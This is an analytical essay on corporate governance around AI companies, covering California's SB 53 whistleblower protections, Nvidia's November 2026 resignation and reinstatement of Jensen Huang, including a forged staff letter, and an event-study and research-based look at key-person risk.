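Wang wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Early in 2026 the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company dismissed a critic for breaking its rules or used a broken rule as a pretext.

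### What protects staff who object

Staff asked for better protection well before these disputes. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the employees about AI was legal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline is less useful for complaints about the people who decide how to handle them.

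California addressed part of the 2024 letter with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is the more important because it covers dangers that don't involve any breach of the law.

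The law's definitions are narrow, however. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on advertising and sees an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

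SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. If a safety researcher finds that a model could help someone attack a city's water supply, and that managers plan to release it anyway, the law protects the researcher for telling a manager, a colleague with the authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect the researcher for telling a newspaper, posting on X or sending the test results to METR.

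If the company then dismisses the researcher, the researcher can sue and must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for a legitimate reason. If an employee has not made a protected report, a Californian company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason.

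Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these warnings. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell their directors and officers about reports at least every quarter. This would give directors a source of information besides the chief executive. Toner complained that OpenAI's old board heard only what the chief executive chose to tell it.

SB 53 would probably not have helped the three researchers much. METR is not a public authority, so the law does not cover Korbak's conversations with it. Wang's dispute was about access to an email account. Balesni has the best argument because he was talking to directors and executives, but he would need to show that he had warned them of a specific danger and not merely discussed a project. In their letter, the three did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

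The other ways of applying pressure have different risks. Posting a complaint on an internal Slack channel carries little risk if the subject is a donation, though the employer can see who wrote it. An open letter names its signatories, but a company would find it awkward to punish 394 people at once. Talking to a reporter can break a confidentiality agreement, and an employee who does so anonymously depends on the reporter to protect their identity and on leaving no trace. The employees who gave to a rival super PAC had more legal protection, because California bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities.

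People who resign can speak more freely because they can no longer be dismissed. Coxon could criticise Anthropic without worrying about his next performance review. But former employees still owe the company confidentiality and no longer see what it does next. Colleagues who keep them informed risk dismissal themselves.

SB 53 therefore protects a researcher who takes a technical warning to officials, who may need weeks to understand it, but not one who takes it to METR, whose staff could assess it in a day. Companies could fill much of this gap by agreeing in writing with each evaluator which employees may talk to it and what they may share. If OpenAI had done so before the Hugging Face inquiry began, both it and Korbak would have had a written rule to cite.

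## Nvidia's founder resigns and is reinstated, November 2026

Nvidia designs the processors on which most frontier labs train their models. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and had led it ever since when its board accepted his resignation in November 2026. Employees tried to bring him back, and the same directors voted unanimously to reinstate him twelve days after accepting his resignation.

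### The resignation

In early November, news organisations reported that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate with the help of outside lawyers. The board said it had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. In *A Message to Our Company*, an email to staff that Nvidia published the same day, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate.

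The directors had business reasons to look into Huang's private life. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, described reported relationships with an Nvidia executive and a Chinese technology executive, whom US officials reportedly suspected of being a spy. The Chinese executive also led a major Nvidia customer, according to Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, co-written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques of Yale. A relationship with a customer's leader gives a chief executive a conflict of interest, and US law restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China. According to the same article, Huang had also misled the board about his relationships.

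On 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation. Huang resigned the next day, before the investigators could have learned much.

Reports differ by a day on when Huang left. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that listed companies must file after important events, shows that the board accepted his resignation on Wednesday 11 November, with immediate effect. The company announced it the next day. Huang was therefore gone for 12 days, 11 of them after the announcement.

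Huang gave up his board seat as well as his job. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim CEO and kept her finance role. Harvey Jones, a venture investor and director since 1993, became Nvidia's first chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation and said it expected its "customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption."

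Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower that morning but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

### Refusal and return

On Tuesday 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly results that beat expectations. The same day, Jones said the board "does not intend to reinstate" Huang, who had offered to come back. The Jerusalem Post's *Why did Nvidia decide to reverse its stance on reinstating Jensen Huang?* confirms the date.

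On 18 November, a week after the resignation, Jones told employees that the directors had acted over Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to Tian. OpenAI's board had accused Altman of much the same thing in 2023, but Jones himself explained the decision to staff.

The good results did not help Nvidia's share price. American shares fell sharply at the end of that week and closed on Friday 20 November in a correction, at least 10% below their recent peak. Over the weekend President Trump said publicly that Huang had "learned a big lesson".

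On Monday 23 November Nvidia announced that it had reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and a director. After "a series of discussions and meetings" with him, the board was now satisfied about his candour and his ability to lead. Input "from senior levels of the United States government" had also made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones remained chair, and Kress went back to being only chief financial officer.

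### What Nvidia's staff did

The clearest signs of discontent inside the company came from its own message boards. The Korean news report *젠슨 황 복귀 안 하면 집단 사직"⋯엔비디아 임원 서한은 '가짜'* (김, 2026) relayed Wired's finding that posts defending Huang on an internal suggestion board had drawn about 1,600 comments. Some people may have commented several times and others may have disagreed, so the total doesn't show how many employees supported him. But employees were writting where their managers could see their names, which takes more courage than signing a web form.

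An employee also wrote to the board and senior executives that "irreplaceable talent" might leave if they did not reinstate Huang. "Talent at Nvidia is now contemplating departing", the employee wrote in the letter, which Borja (2026) reported on 17 November in *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated*. This was one person's account of what colleagues were considering. It may well have been accurate, but the directors could not tell from it how many people would leave or when.

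The public petition was much larger and much harder to interpret. It called for transparency and an independent investigation as well as Huang's return, according to Fathima Zahra H in *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*. CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* quoted its organisers as arguing that Huang "may have been forced out without due process". The speed of his departure gives that concern some support, since the board accepted his resignation within three days of expressing confidence in him.

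Anyone could sign, and most of the signatories did not work at Nvidia.

| Reported | All signatures | Signatories who said they worked at Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | More than 150,000 | More than 7,500 |
| 16 November | More than 170,000 | Almost 9,000 |
| 23 November | More than 180,000 | No figure reported |

The figures for 15 November come from Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026), which noted that nobody could verify the signatures. CBS News reported the second set of figures, and Scribner's *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (2026) gave the last total.

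Only about one signatory in 20, or 9,000 people, claimed to be an Nvidia employee. Nvidia had 36,000 employees at the start of 2025 and has grown since, so even if all those claims were true, at most a quarter of the staff signed. That is five times the share that signed Google's petition against Project Maven in 2018, but far below the 97% who signed at OpenAI. The other 160,000 or so signatories had no work to withhold from Nvidia. Some may have been customers or shareholders, but the board had no obvious reason to give way to those who were neither.

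### A forged ultimatum

On 13 November a more alarming letter spread on X. It appeared to come from Nvidia's technical leaders, who threatened to leave for SpaceX unless the whole board resigned and Huang returned. The names on it included Ian Buck, a vice-president whom many saw as a possible successor; Bill Dally, the chief scientist; Michael Kagan, the chief technology officer; and Chris Malachowsky, who had founded the company with Huang.

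The letter urging Jensen Huang's return was a fake. 김 explained that somebody had taken the letter OpenAI's employees sent their board in November 2023 and replaced OpenAI with Nvidia, Altman with Huang and Microsoft with Musk. A second Korean report, *엔비디아 임원들 연명 ‘젠슨 황 복귀 촉구 서한’은 가짜 문건* (이, 2026), reached the same conclusion.

The best evidence of forgery is the text itself, which complains about Huang's removal in nearly the same words that OpenAI's staff used about Altman's. The forger kept the detail of a new team waiting for the signatories but replaced Microsoft's research group with "Terafab", a SpaceX project that Huang and Musk would supposedly lead together, according to *「輝達高層集體逼宮」嗆跳槽SpaceX*, a report from 東森美洲電視, a Chinese-language television network in Los Angeles.

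X soon attached a note saying that no news report had confirmed such a letter. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice-president of applied deep learning research, also denied any involvement and called the letter fake. PlayGround.ru, a Russian games site, reported his denial in *Вице-президент NVIDIA назвал фальшивым письмо с требованием вернуть Дженсена Хуанга*. The site would be a weak source by itself, but its report fits the comparison with the 2023 letter.

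People had some excuse for believing it. Musk did post that day about a petition to reinstate Huang, and people who remembered the staff revolt at OpenAI might have expected Nvidia's engineers to do something similar.

The real campaign had no employer ready to hire everyone who left, a detail the forger had added. Musk campaigned for Huang but is not known to have offered jobs to Nvidia's engineers. Few companies could have hired thousands of chip designers at once, so engineers who wanted to leave in protest would have had to find jobs on their own.

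### Why the directors changed their minds

Scribner listed five explanations for the reversal: Trump's intervention, the fall in the share price, the backlash from staff and Silicon Valley, the lack of an obvious successor, and a compromise that let the board keep investigating. All five probably mattered. But on 17 November the board refused to take Huang back, and by 23 November it had agreed to, so a good explanation has to include something that changed in those six days.

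Staff pressure is a weak explanation for the directors' reversal. By 16 November the petition had about 94% of the signatures it would have a week later, including nearly 9,000 from people who said they were employees. The letter warning of lost talent was public by the 17th. The directors refused anyway. Jones's meeting with employees on the 18th may have shown him that they were angrier than he had thought, and directors might have expected resignations to follow later, since few people leave a job within a week. Still, no known employee action after the refusal was as large as those before it.

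Customers had even less power. Some had reason to want Huang back, including Musk, whose AI business runs on Nvidia's processors. So did the many young companies that Nvidia finances. According to Chittum's *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession* (2026), Kress had indicated during her short time in charge that she was willing to reconsider some of that financing, and Huang's return made it more likely to continue. The board named customers among those whose interests his return would serve. But a customer that disliked the new management would have struggled to find enough comparable chips elsewhere, so a threat to stop buying would not have been very believable.

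Nvidia lacked a successor on 17 November just as much as on the 23rd. Scribner reported that some people doubted Kress, who had spent her career in finance, could match Huang's technical knowledge, and the board was considering executives from several industries. Its first enquiries may have gone badly, but more likely the vacancy made the directors less able to resist other pressure. A board with a respected engineer ready to take over could have told investors to be patient.

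Robert Armstrong blamed Huang for this in The Straits Times' *Why Nvidia had no choice but to take back Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that Nvidia had had no chair and no succession plan, and that its organisation chart was "a mess of arrows all leading to one man." He thought Huang would still be out of a job if he had been a better chief executive before the scandal. This conclusion is awkward because it means a founder can protect himself by neglecting one of his duties. It also puts too little blame on the directors. Planning for a chief executive's departure is the board's job too, and Jones had been on the board since the year Nvidia was founded.

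#### The share price

By Scribner's count, Nvidia's market value fell more than $2.5 trillion from its peak as the scandal unfolded. On 23 November the shares rose 31%, which added nearly $1 trillion, according to Parekh. It was their best day in more than 20 years.

Huang's resignation cannot explain the whole fall. A 31% rise that added nearly $1 trillion implies that Nvidia was worth a little over $3 trillion on the previous Friday and more than $5.5 trillion at its peak. On the morning Nvidia announced the resignation, its value fell by up to 14% at the opening, to below $4 trillion, so it was worth at most about $4.7 trillion the evening before. It had therefore lost roughly $1 trillion before the public knew Huang was leaving. Investors may have been reacting to the scandal, or to wider doubts about spending on AI.

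The recovery is ambiguous in the same way. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7% on the day Huang returned. If Nvidia made up 6% of the index, its jump would have added less than two percentage points, and the rest would have come from other companies. Investors may have thought Huang mattered to those companies too, or they may have been ready to buy after a bad week and taken his return as a reason.

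Chittum asked whether a broader market fall had simply become a convenient argument for Huang's supporters. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager whose firm owns Nvidia shares, thought the board had its answer, since excellent results had not lifted the share price. Huang's return did not remove investors' other worries, including public opposition to data centres and the share of demand for Nvidia's chips that came from companies it finances.

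The true cause of the fall in Nvidia's share price may not have mattered much to the directors. If shareholders believed that Huang's absence was costing them hundreds of billions of dollars, they would blame the board for every further loss, and his return would probably raise the price even if they were wrong.

#### The president

Trump's intervention also came at the right time to have influenced the board. He told CNBC that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly". "I convinced them," he said. "I made the deal." Trump's word alone would be weak evidence because he likes to take credit, but the board acknowledged advice from senior levels of the government. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* also concluded that he had "set the stage" for the return after days of pressure from shareholders and staff.

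His involvement dealt with the hardest objection to Huang's return. A board could hardly reinstate a man whom the government considered a security risk, however much the share price fell. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, had said it was outrageous not to see the affair as a security risk, CBS News reported. Unlike federal agencies, directors have no means of investigating a foreign intelligence service. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor who wanted Huang back, wrote that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance "gave the Board what they needed to bring Jensen back."

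Nvidia also depends on the government more than most companies do. It needs federal licences to sell advanced chips to China, and the administration can loosen or tighten the rules at short notice. Even without a threat from Trump, the directors knew that refusing him could be expensive.

The most likely explanation is that the fall in the market made the directors want Huang back, the government's assurance allowed them to take him, and they had no other candidate. Staff pressure helped, but it had not been enough on 17 November. His return apparently still surprised outsiders. People had staked more than $11 million on three related questions on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket, and Tian reported that the odds flipped within minutes of Nvidia's announcement, not during the weekend when Trump was speaking up for Huang.

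### The board's reasons and its critics

Sonnenfeld, who has studied boards for five decades, said he had never seen a weaker one than Nvidia's. In an article, he, Tian and Henriques objected mainly that the directors had acted before their investigators could finish. They compared Huang with chief executives who lost their jobs for good over relationships or dishonesty, such as Mark Hurd of the computer maker HP in 2010 and Harry Stonecipher of Boeing in 2005. Apple took Steve Jobs back after forcing him out, but only 12 years later, after he had learned how to lead.

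The comparison with HP and Boeing is a little unfair to Nvidia's board. Hurd and Stonecipher were professional managers whom their boards had brought in, and each had held the job for only a few years. Their boards could replace them more easily than Nvidia's could replace a founder after 33 years. This explains why Nvidia's directors acted differently, but they may still have been wrong.

Other experts were also critical. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* quoted one who called the decision a "lack of courage". Nick Reese, who teaches global affairs at New York University, told Chittum it was clearly an attempt to restore market confidence. That is a milder criticism than it sounds, because protecting shareholders from a large loss is a normal part of the job for a listed company's board. Fortune reported that governance experts were divided.

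The board's statement about candour is its weakest. On 18 November Jones told staff that Huang had not been candid. Five days later, after talking to him, the directors were satisfied that he was. He may have told them everything in those meetings, but directors who believe that someone has misled them cannot establish that he has stopped by asking him again. They need to check his answers against documents and other witnesses, which they had already hired a law firm to do.

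The statement about national security is stronger, but the directors relied on the government for it, and the president was publicly campaigning for Huang's return. "We have to protect our geniuses," he told CNBC. He also suggested that an investigation had cleared Huang but, as Scribner noted, gave no details. Nvidia did not say which officials had advised it. The directors were right to listen if intelligence officials had examined the evidence and told them they had no concerns, but the advice deserved much less weight if it came mainly from politicians who wanted Huang back.

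The directors could have avoided much of this by putting Huang on leave on 11 November. Kress could have run the company while the lawyers worked, and shareholders would have known that he might return. The shares would probably still have fallen, and the board would have faced weeks or months of uncertainty, but it would not have had to declare him unfit and then reverse that judgment within a fortnight.

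If the investigation goes badly for Huang, the directors would have to remove him a second time, after telling everyone that they had "every confidence" in him. He also now knows how long they held out before reinstating him. If it clears him, people will reasonably ask why the directors accepted his resignation before the investigation had properly begun.

### What changed at Nvidia

Huang returned to more formal oversight than he had before he resigned. Nvidia had no chair until November. Jones now sets the board's agenda, so Huang no longer has an obvious way to keep an awkward subject off it. But Jones has served with Huang for 33 years. Under stock exchange rules, a long friendship doesn't prevent a director from being classed as independent, as long as the director has no job at the company or substantial business with it.

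The board also created a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee risks in those areas. Nvidia said the committee was hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would bring in specialist advisers.

The company was also looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post whose holder would report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. A compliance officer who reports to the chief executive may hesitate to investigate a sale that the chief executive wants, or a customer with whom he has a personal connection. Reporting to independent directors lets the officer take such problems straight to them, if they are willing to listen.

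These changes would help the board find out about a problem like the one that led to Huang's resignation, but they would not make him easier to replace. Nvidia did not mention a deputy or a succession plan when it announced his return, and Armstrong thought the lack of both had left the board without a choice. The investigation is a good reason for the board to prepare a successor, since it may need a new chief executive at short notice.

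Nvidia says the investigation by Kim and his firm will "proceed to conclusion", and Huang has promised to cooperate. It covers the reported foreign intelligence effort, and the board said at the start that it would examine all available information, including whether anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets. Nvidia has not said whether it will publish the full results. OpenAI did not publish the full results of the WilmerHale review.

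Other inquiries are outside the board's control. Tian described a national security inquiry, and reports by Reuters and Bloomberg that smugglers had taken restricted Nvidia chips to China, where some reached military buyers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting. As of mid-November, Huang was also due to testify to House committees in December, according to an Al Jazeera report linked in the article. Parekh added that Huang now owed his job partly to President Trump. Members of Congress may well ask Huang what Trump expects in return.

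### How Nvidia differs from a frontier lab

Like Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, Huang could not vote himself back in, and he got his job back because other people wanted him to have it. Each Nvidia share carries one vote, and he owns less than 4% of the shares, so his legal position was far weaker than Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta or Musk's at SpaceX.

Nvidia's shareholders had more power than OpenAI's investors did. They elect every director each year, normally in June, and could have voted out the board that had let Huang go. They could also sell their shares before the vote, and the directors could see investors' reaction in the share price, which changed every few seconds.

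Nvidia is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors had no mission like OpenAI's to weigh against the value of its shares. Once they believed that Huang posed no security risk and that his absence was hurting shareholders, they had a reasonable legal argument for taking him back, even though it made them look bad.

Because Nvidia is a listed company, its employees could sell their vested shares without a tender offer, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, but the fall in Nvidia's share price reduced the value of the shares they had yet to receive. Unvested shares worth $1 million at the peak were worth roughly $550,000 by 20 November and about $730,000 on the day Huang returned. Such a fall makes employees want the founder back even if they never admired him, but it also means they forfeit less if they leave.

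But a mass departure would have hurt Nvidia more slowly than a frontier lab in the middle of a training run. Nvidia designs its chips years before it sells them, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Because customers had already placed large orders, Nvidia could have kept shipping processors long after losing its best designers. The damage would have appeared later, in chips that were delayed or fell behind a competitor's. Huang's short absence therefore shows little about how Nvidia would do without him. The results announced on 17 November were for a quarter in which he had still been in charge.

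## How much depends on a few people: measuring key-person risk

Nvidia's shares rose by almost a third on the day Jensen Huang returned. A standard method in finance shows why that gain should not be treated as his value to the company. Economists have found better evidence in unplanned events, such as a chief executive's illness or a scientist's early death.

### Three kinds of dependence

A company can depend on its chief executive for funding and alliances, because investors, suppliers and politicians may trust the person more than the company. Some of them may withdraw their support when that person leaves, and the effects tend to show quickly. A share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was in doubt within a day of Sam Altman's dismissal.

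Dependence on researchers with rare knowledge is harder to see. If the only engineer who understands a piece of training software resigns, nothing may go wrong until the software fails months later. Outsiders then see that a model is late but can't tell why.

A team can also be worth more than its members separately. Dario Amodei has said of the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together." Contrary Research counted 14 other researchers who eventually followed him. OpenAI could hire equally able people, but they would not have spent years learning to work together. A rival that hired only one member of the group would also have missed much of its value.

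Before a board pays to reduce a company's dependence on a few people, it needs to know what the company depends on them for. A deputy whom investors trust may be no help with a failing training run, and good documentation can't replace trust between colleagues.

### An event study of Huang's exit and return

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. It starts from the abnormal return:

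abnormal return = the share's return − the return expected from the market

The expected return is usually the market's return that day multiplied by beta, a number for how strongly the share tends to move with the market. A share with a beta of 2 typically rises 2% when the market rises 1%. (The full formula adds a constant, which is close to zero over one day.)

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. Its shares closed 4.34% lower at $166.19, and the S&P 500 fell 0.35%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). When the board reinstated him on 23 November, Nvidia's shares rose 31.48% and the index rose 4.73%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The table uses two plausible betas. Its company values are approximate and assume about 24 billion shares.

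| | Exit, 12 November | Return, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's return | −4.34% | +31.48% |
| S&P 500's return | −0.35% | +4.73% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 1 | −3.99% | +26.75% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 2 | −3.64% | +22.02% |
| Nvidia's value the evening before | $4.2 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Abnormal change in dollars | −$150 billion to −$170 billion | +$680 billion to +$830 billion |

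If these figures measured Huang's value, they should be roughly equal on the two days, but the return-day figure is four to five times the other.

Part of the gap arises because share prices react to surprises, and the resignation probably surprised few investors. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that Huang would leave by the end of the year had reached 83%, according to AsiaOne's *Who would be next CEO at Nvidia?* (2026), a Reuters report. The correction depends almost entirely on the odds shareholders assumed, which nobody can observe. If they agreed with Polymarket, the price change reflected only the remaining 17% of the effect, and the full effect of losing Huang would be $166 billion divided by 0.17, or almost $1 trillion, which is close to the return-day figure. If they had put the odds at 95%, the full effect would be $3.3 trillion, which is absurdly high, since it is most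 of the company's value.

A longer period would capture the earlier selling, but also the effects of other news. Nvidia lost $600 billion of value in the days before the resignation, partly from fear that Huang would go. It had fallen 27% since October's record, and Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (2026) attributed the first part of that fall to worries that AI shares in general were overpriced. On 5 November, technology and chip shares led a steep sell-off after Democrats won the midterm elections, which investors saw as a threat to data centres (Compton, 2026, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*).

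Nvidia's share price between Huang's exit and return is no easier to interpret. AI shares were still falling on 19 November on worries that the boom was over, even as Anthropic's shares made a strong debut, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street continues on losing streak as Dow drops 1,100 points* (2026). Between the close on 12 November and the close on the 20th, the S&P 500 fell 9% and Nvidia fell a little over a fifth. A share with a beta of 2 would have fallen 18% even with Huang still in charge, while a beta of 1 would leave more than half of Nvidia's fall unexplained.

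The day Huang returned also brought several pieces of news at once. Futures already pointed to a rise before Nvidia announced his reinstatement, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). President Trump wrote afterwards that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect*, 2026). Shareholders therefore learned on one day that they had their chief executive back, that he was less likely to face prosecution and that the president supported the company. But congressional investigations would continue, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had promised to use his party's "full power" to investigate (Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026).

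Shares of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's closest rival, rose 5.9% when Huang left, which made sense if investors thought a weaker Nvidia would lose customers to AMD. They should then have fallen when he came back, but they rose 6.9%, so something besides the prospect of a stronger Nvidia was lifting chip shares that day. It may have been relief about AI spending as a whole, for which Huang was the best-known advocate. Nvidia's abnormal return falls to about 16%, or $510 billion, when measured against four other chip makers (AMD, Intel, Marvell and Micron), which rose 15% on average. But this comparison may remove some of Huang's own effect, if the others rose because he had returned.

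Share prices also move at random. Suppose Nvidia's shares typically move 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. An abnormal fall of 4% is then unremarkable, while a rise of 22% or more is far outside the normal range. The return day clearly brought important news, but the test can't separate Huang's effect on the share price from that of the other news.

Even a clean estimate would measure Huang's value only relative to what investors expected in his place, which was an interim CEO from finance and an open search. Scribner (2026) reports in *11 names to watch in the Jensen Huang succession search* that Huang had several dozen direct reports, many with narrow jobs, and that besides him only Colette Kress had much visibility across the company. Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, also faulted the board for having no credible alternative. Huang would have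 looked less valuable if a respected engineer had been ready to take over, so some of those hundreds of billions reflect poor succession planning.

### Evidence from illness and early death

A company that does badly after someone leaves might have done badly anyway. Chief executives often lose their jobs when a company is already in trouble, and researchers tend to leave when they have lost faith in a project or received a better offer. Illness and early death are closer to random, so several groups of economists have used them to measure the effect of a person's absence.

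*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, linked medical records to the accounts of almost 13,000 Danish companies. Profitability and investment were lower in years when a chief executive spent time in hospital than in other years under the same person. For long stays, operating profit relative to assets fell by roughly one percentage point, or about $1 million for a company with $100 million of assets. Stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The damage was greater in growing companies and in industries that rely on skilled staff, and both descriptions fit AI labs.

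But most of the Danish companies were small or medium-sized, and the chief executive usually came back. A permanent loss could do more harm, or it could do less, because a company that knows its leader is gone can appoint another. The results are most useful for judging absences like that of Fidji Simo, who had to step away from OpenAI's products at short notice because of illness. They are little help in judging the loss of a chief executive whom the staff want back.

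The closest evidence on the loss of key researchers comes from biology and medicine. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Output fell more among those who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist, while working in the same place made less difference, which suggests that they had mainly lost a source of ideas.

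In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen studied how the deaths of 452 leading scientists affected their fields. Collaborators published less in the dead scientist's field, but papers by outsiders rose by about 8%, and an unusually large number of them became highly cited. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader while he or she was alive. This is good for science but less so for a company, because many of the outsiders who take up a neglected idea will work for its competitors. A lab benefits only if it employs people whose ideas the departed leader was holding back.

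*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, came closest to measuring the value of a team. It used American tax and patent records to compare the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. After eight years, the dead inventors' co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Colleagues at the same company who had not invented anything with the dead person were largely unaffected, so disruption to the business can't be the main explanation. The effect was strongest in close-knit teams and came largely from losing the experience that partners had built up by working together.

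I expect the true costs at AI labs to differ from all of these numbers, though it is hard to know whether they are higher or lower.

Unlike a scientist who dies, an engineer who resigns often starts work for a rival the next month, but has usually had time to hand over the work. The inventors mostly worked in small groups, while a frontier model can take hundreds of people, so each partnership may matter less. Eight years is also a very long time in AI. A lab that loses a team cares most about the next six months, which patent data barely capture.

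### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks to its business, which usually include losing senior managers and specialists. Labs that remain private don't have to publish such a list. Anthropic published its list in an S-1 filing on 26 October 2026. The list takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The article's headline mentioned Dario Amodei's reputation alongside extinction and the dispute with the Pentagon.

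A chief executive's reputation is an unusual key-person risk because he can damage the company without leaving. If Amodei angers the government or frightens customers, Anthropic loses business, and having a successor ready helps only if the board is willing to replace him.

Anthropic also disclosed that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. Because the chair normally sets the agenda, directors could find it awkward to bring up replacing her brother, although they can still meet without her.

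Losing founders would also change who controls Anthropic, because their special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would then run the company. Until then, he wrote, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

If each of Anthropic's seven founders had a 5% chance of leaving the group in any year, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than three remained after ten years would be about 10%. But the seven already left one company together, so independence is a poor assumption. A quarrel that drove out five of them would take away much of Anthropic's leadership and the founders' control in the same few months.

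In the short term, Anthropic depends less than most start-ups on its chief executive's ability to raise money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so whoever leads it will need to keep the support of investors and suppliers for years.

Risk factors like these are of limited use for measuring key-person risk. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list many risks without estimating them. An investor would learn more from knowing how many people at a lab can restart a failed training run, or the longest its chief executive has been out of contact.

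### What companies can do about it

The obvious way to reduce dependence on a chief executive is to name a successor, which Nvidia had not done. Huang said in an October interview that he hoped the next chief executive already worked there, but he never named anyone publicly. AFP's *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026) reports that on the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Trump wrote that there was "only one man to take his place", meaning Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive. Eleven days later Trump was taking credit for bringing Huang back. Boards should be suspicious of confident claims that only one person can do a job.

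Naming a successor has drawbacks. Other candidates may leave, and a chief executive may resist because having a good deputy makes a chief executive easier to dismiss. The deputy must also be willing to serve under the circumstances in which the chief executive leaves, as OpenAI's board discovered with Mira Murati. One investor suggested to Reuters that Nvidia might make Kress and the engineer Ian Buck co-CEOs, but that would help only if each had already learned enough of the other's work.

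Giving managers wider authority probably prepares a company for the loss of a leader better than secretly naming a successor. A manager who has run several parts of the company, negotiated with its suppliers and made mistakes can take over more easily than one of several dozen specialists who report to the same person. Wider authority also gives the board some evidence of which managers are capable.

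Retention pay makes people less likely to leave, while documentation and training reduce the harm if they do. In an invented example, an engineer has a 20% chance of resigning this year, and her resignation would cost the lab $200 million in delays, so the expected loss is $40 million. A $10 million bonus that halves the chance cuts the expected loss by $20 million. Spending $5 million to teach a colleague her work, so that her departure would cost only $100 million, achieves the same reduction for half the price. The training also helps if she falls ill or the lab has to dismiss her.

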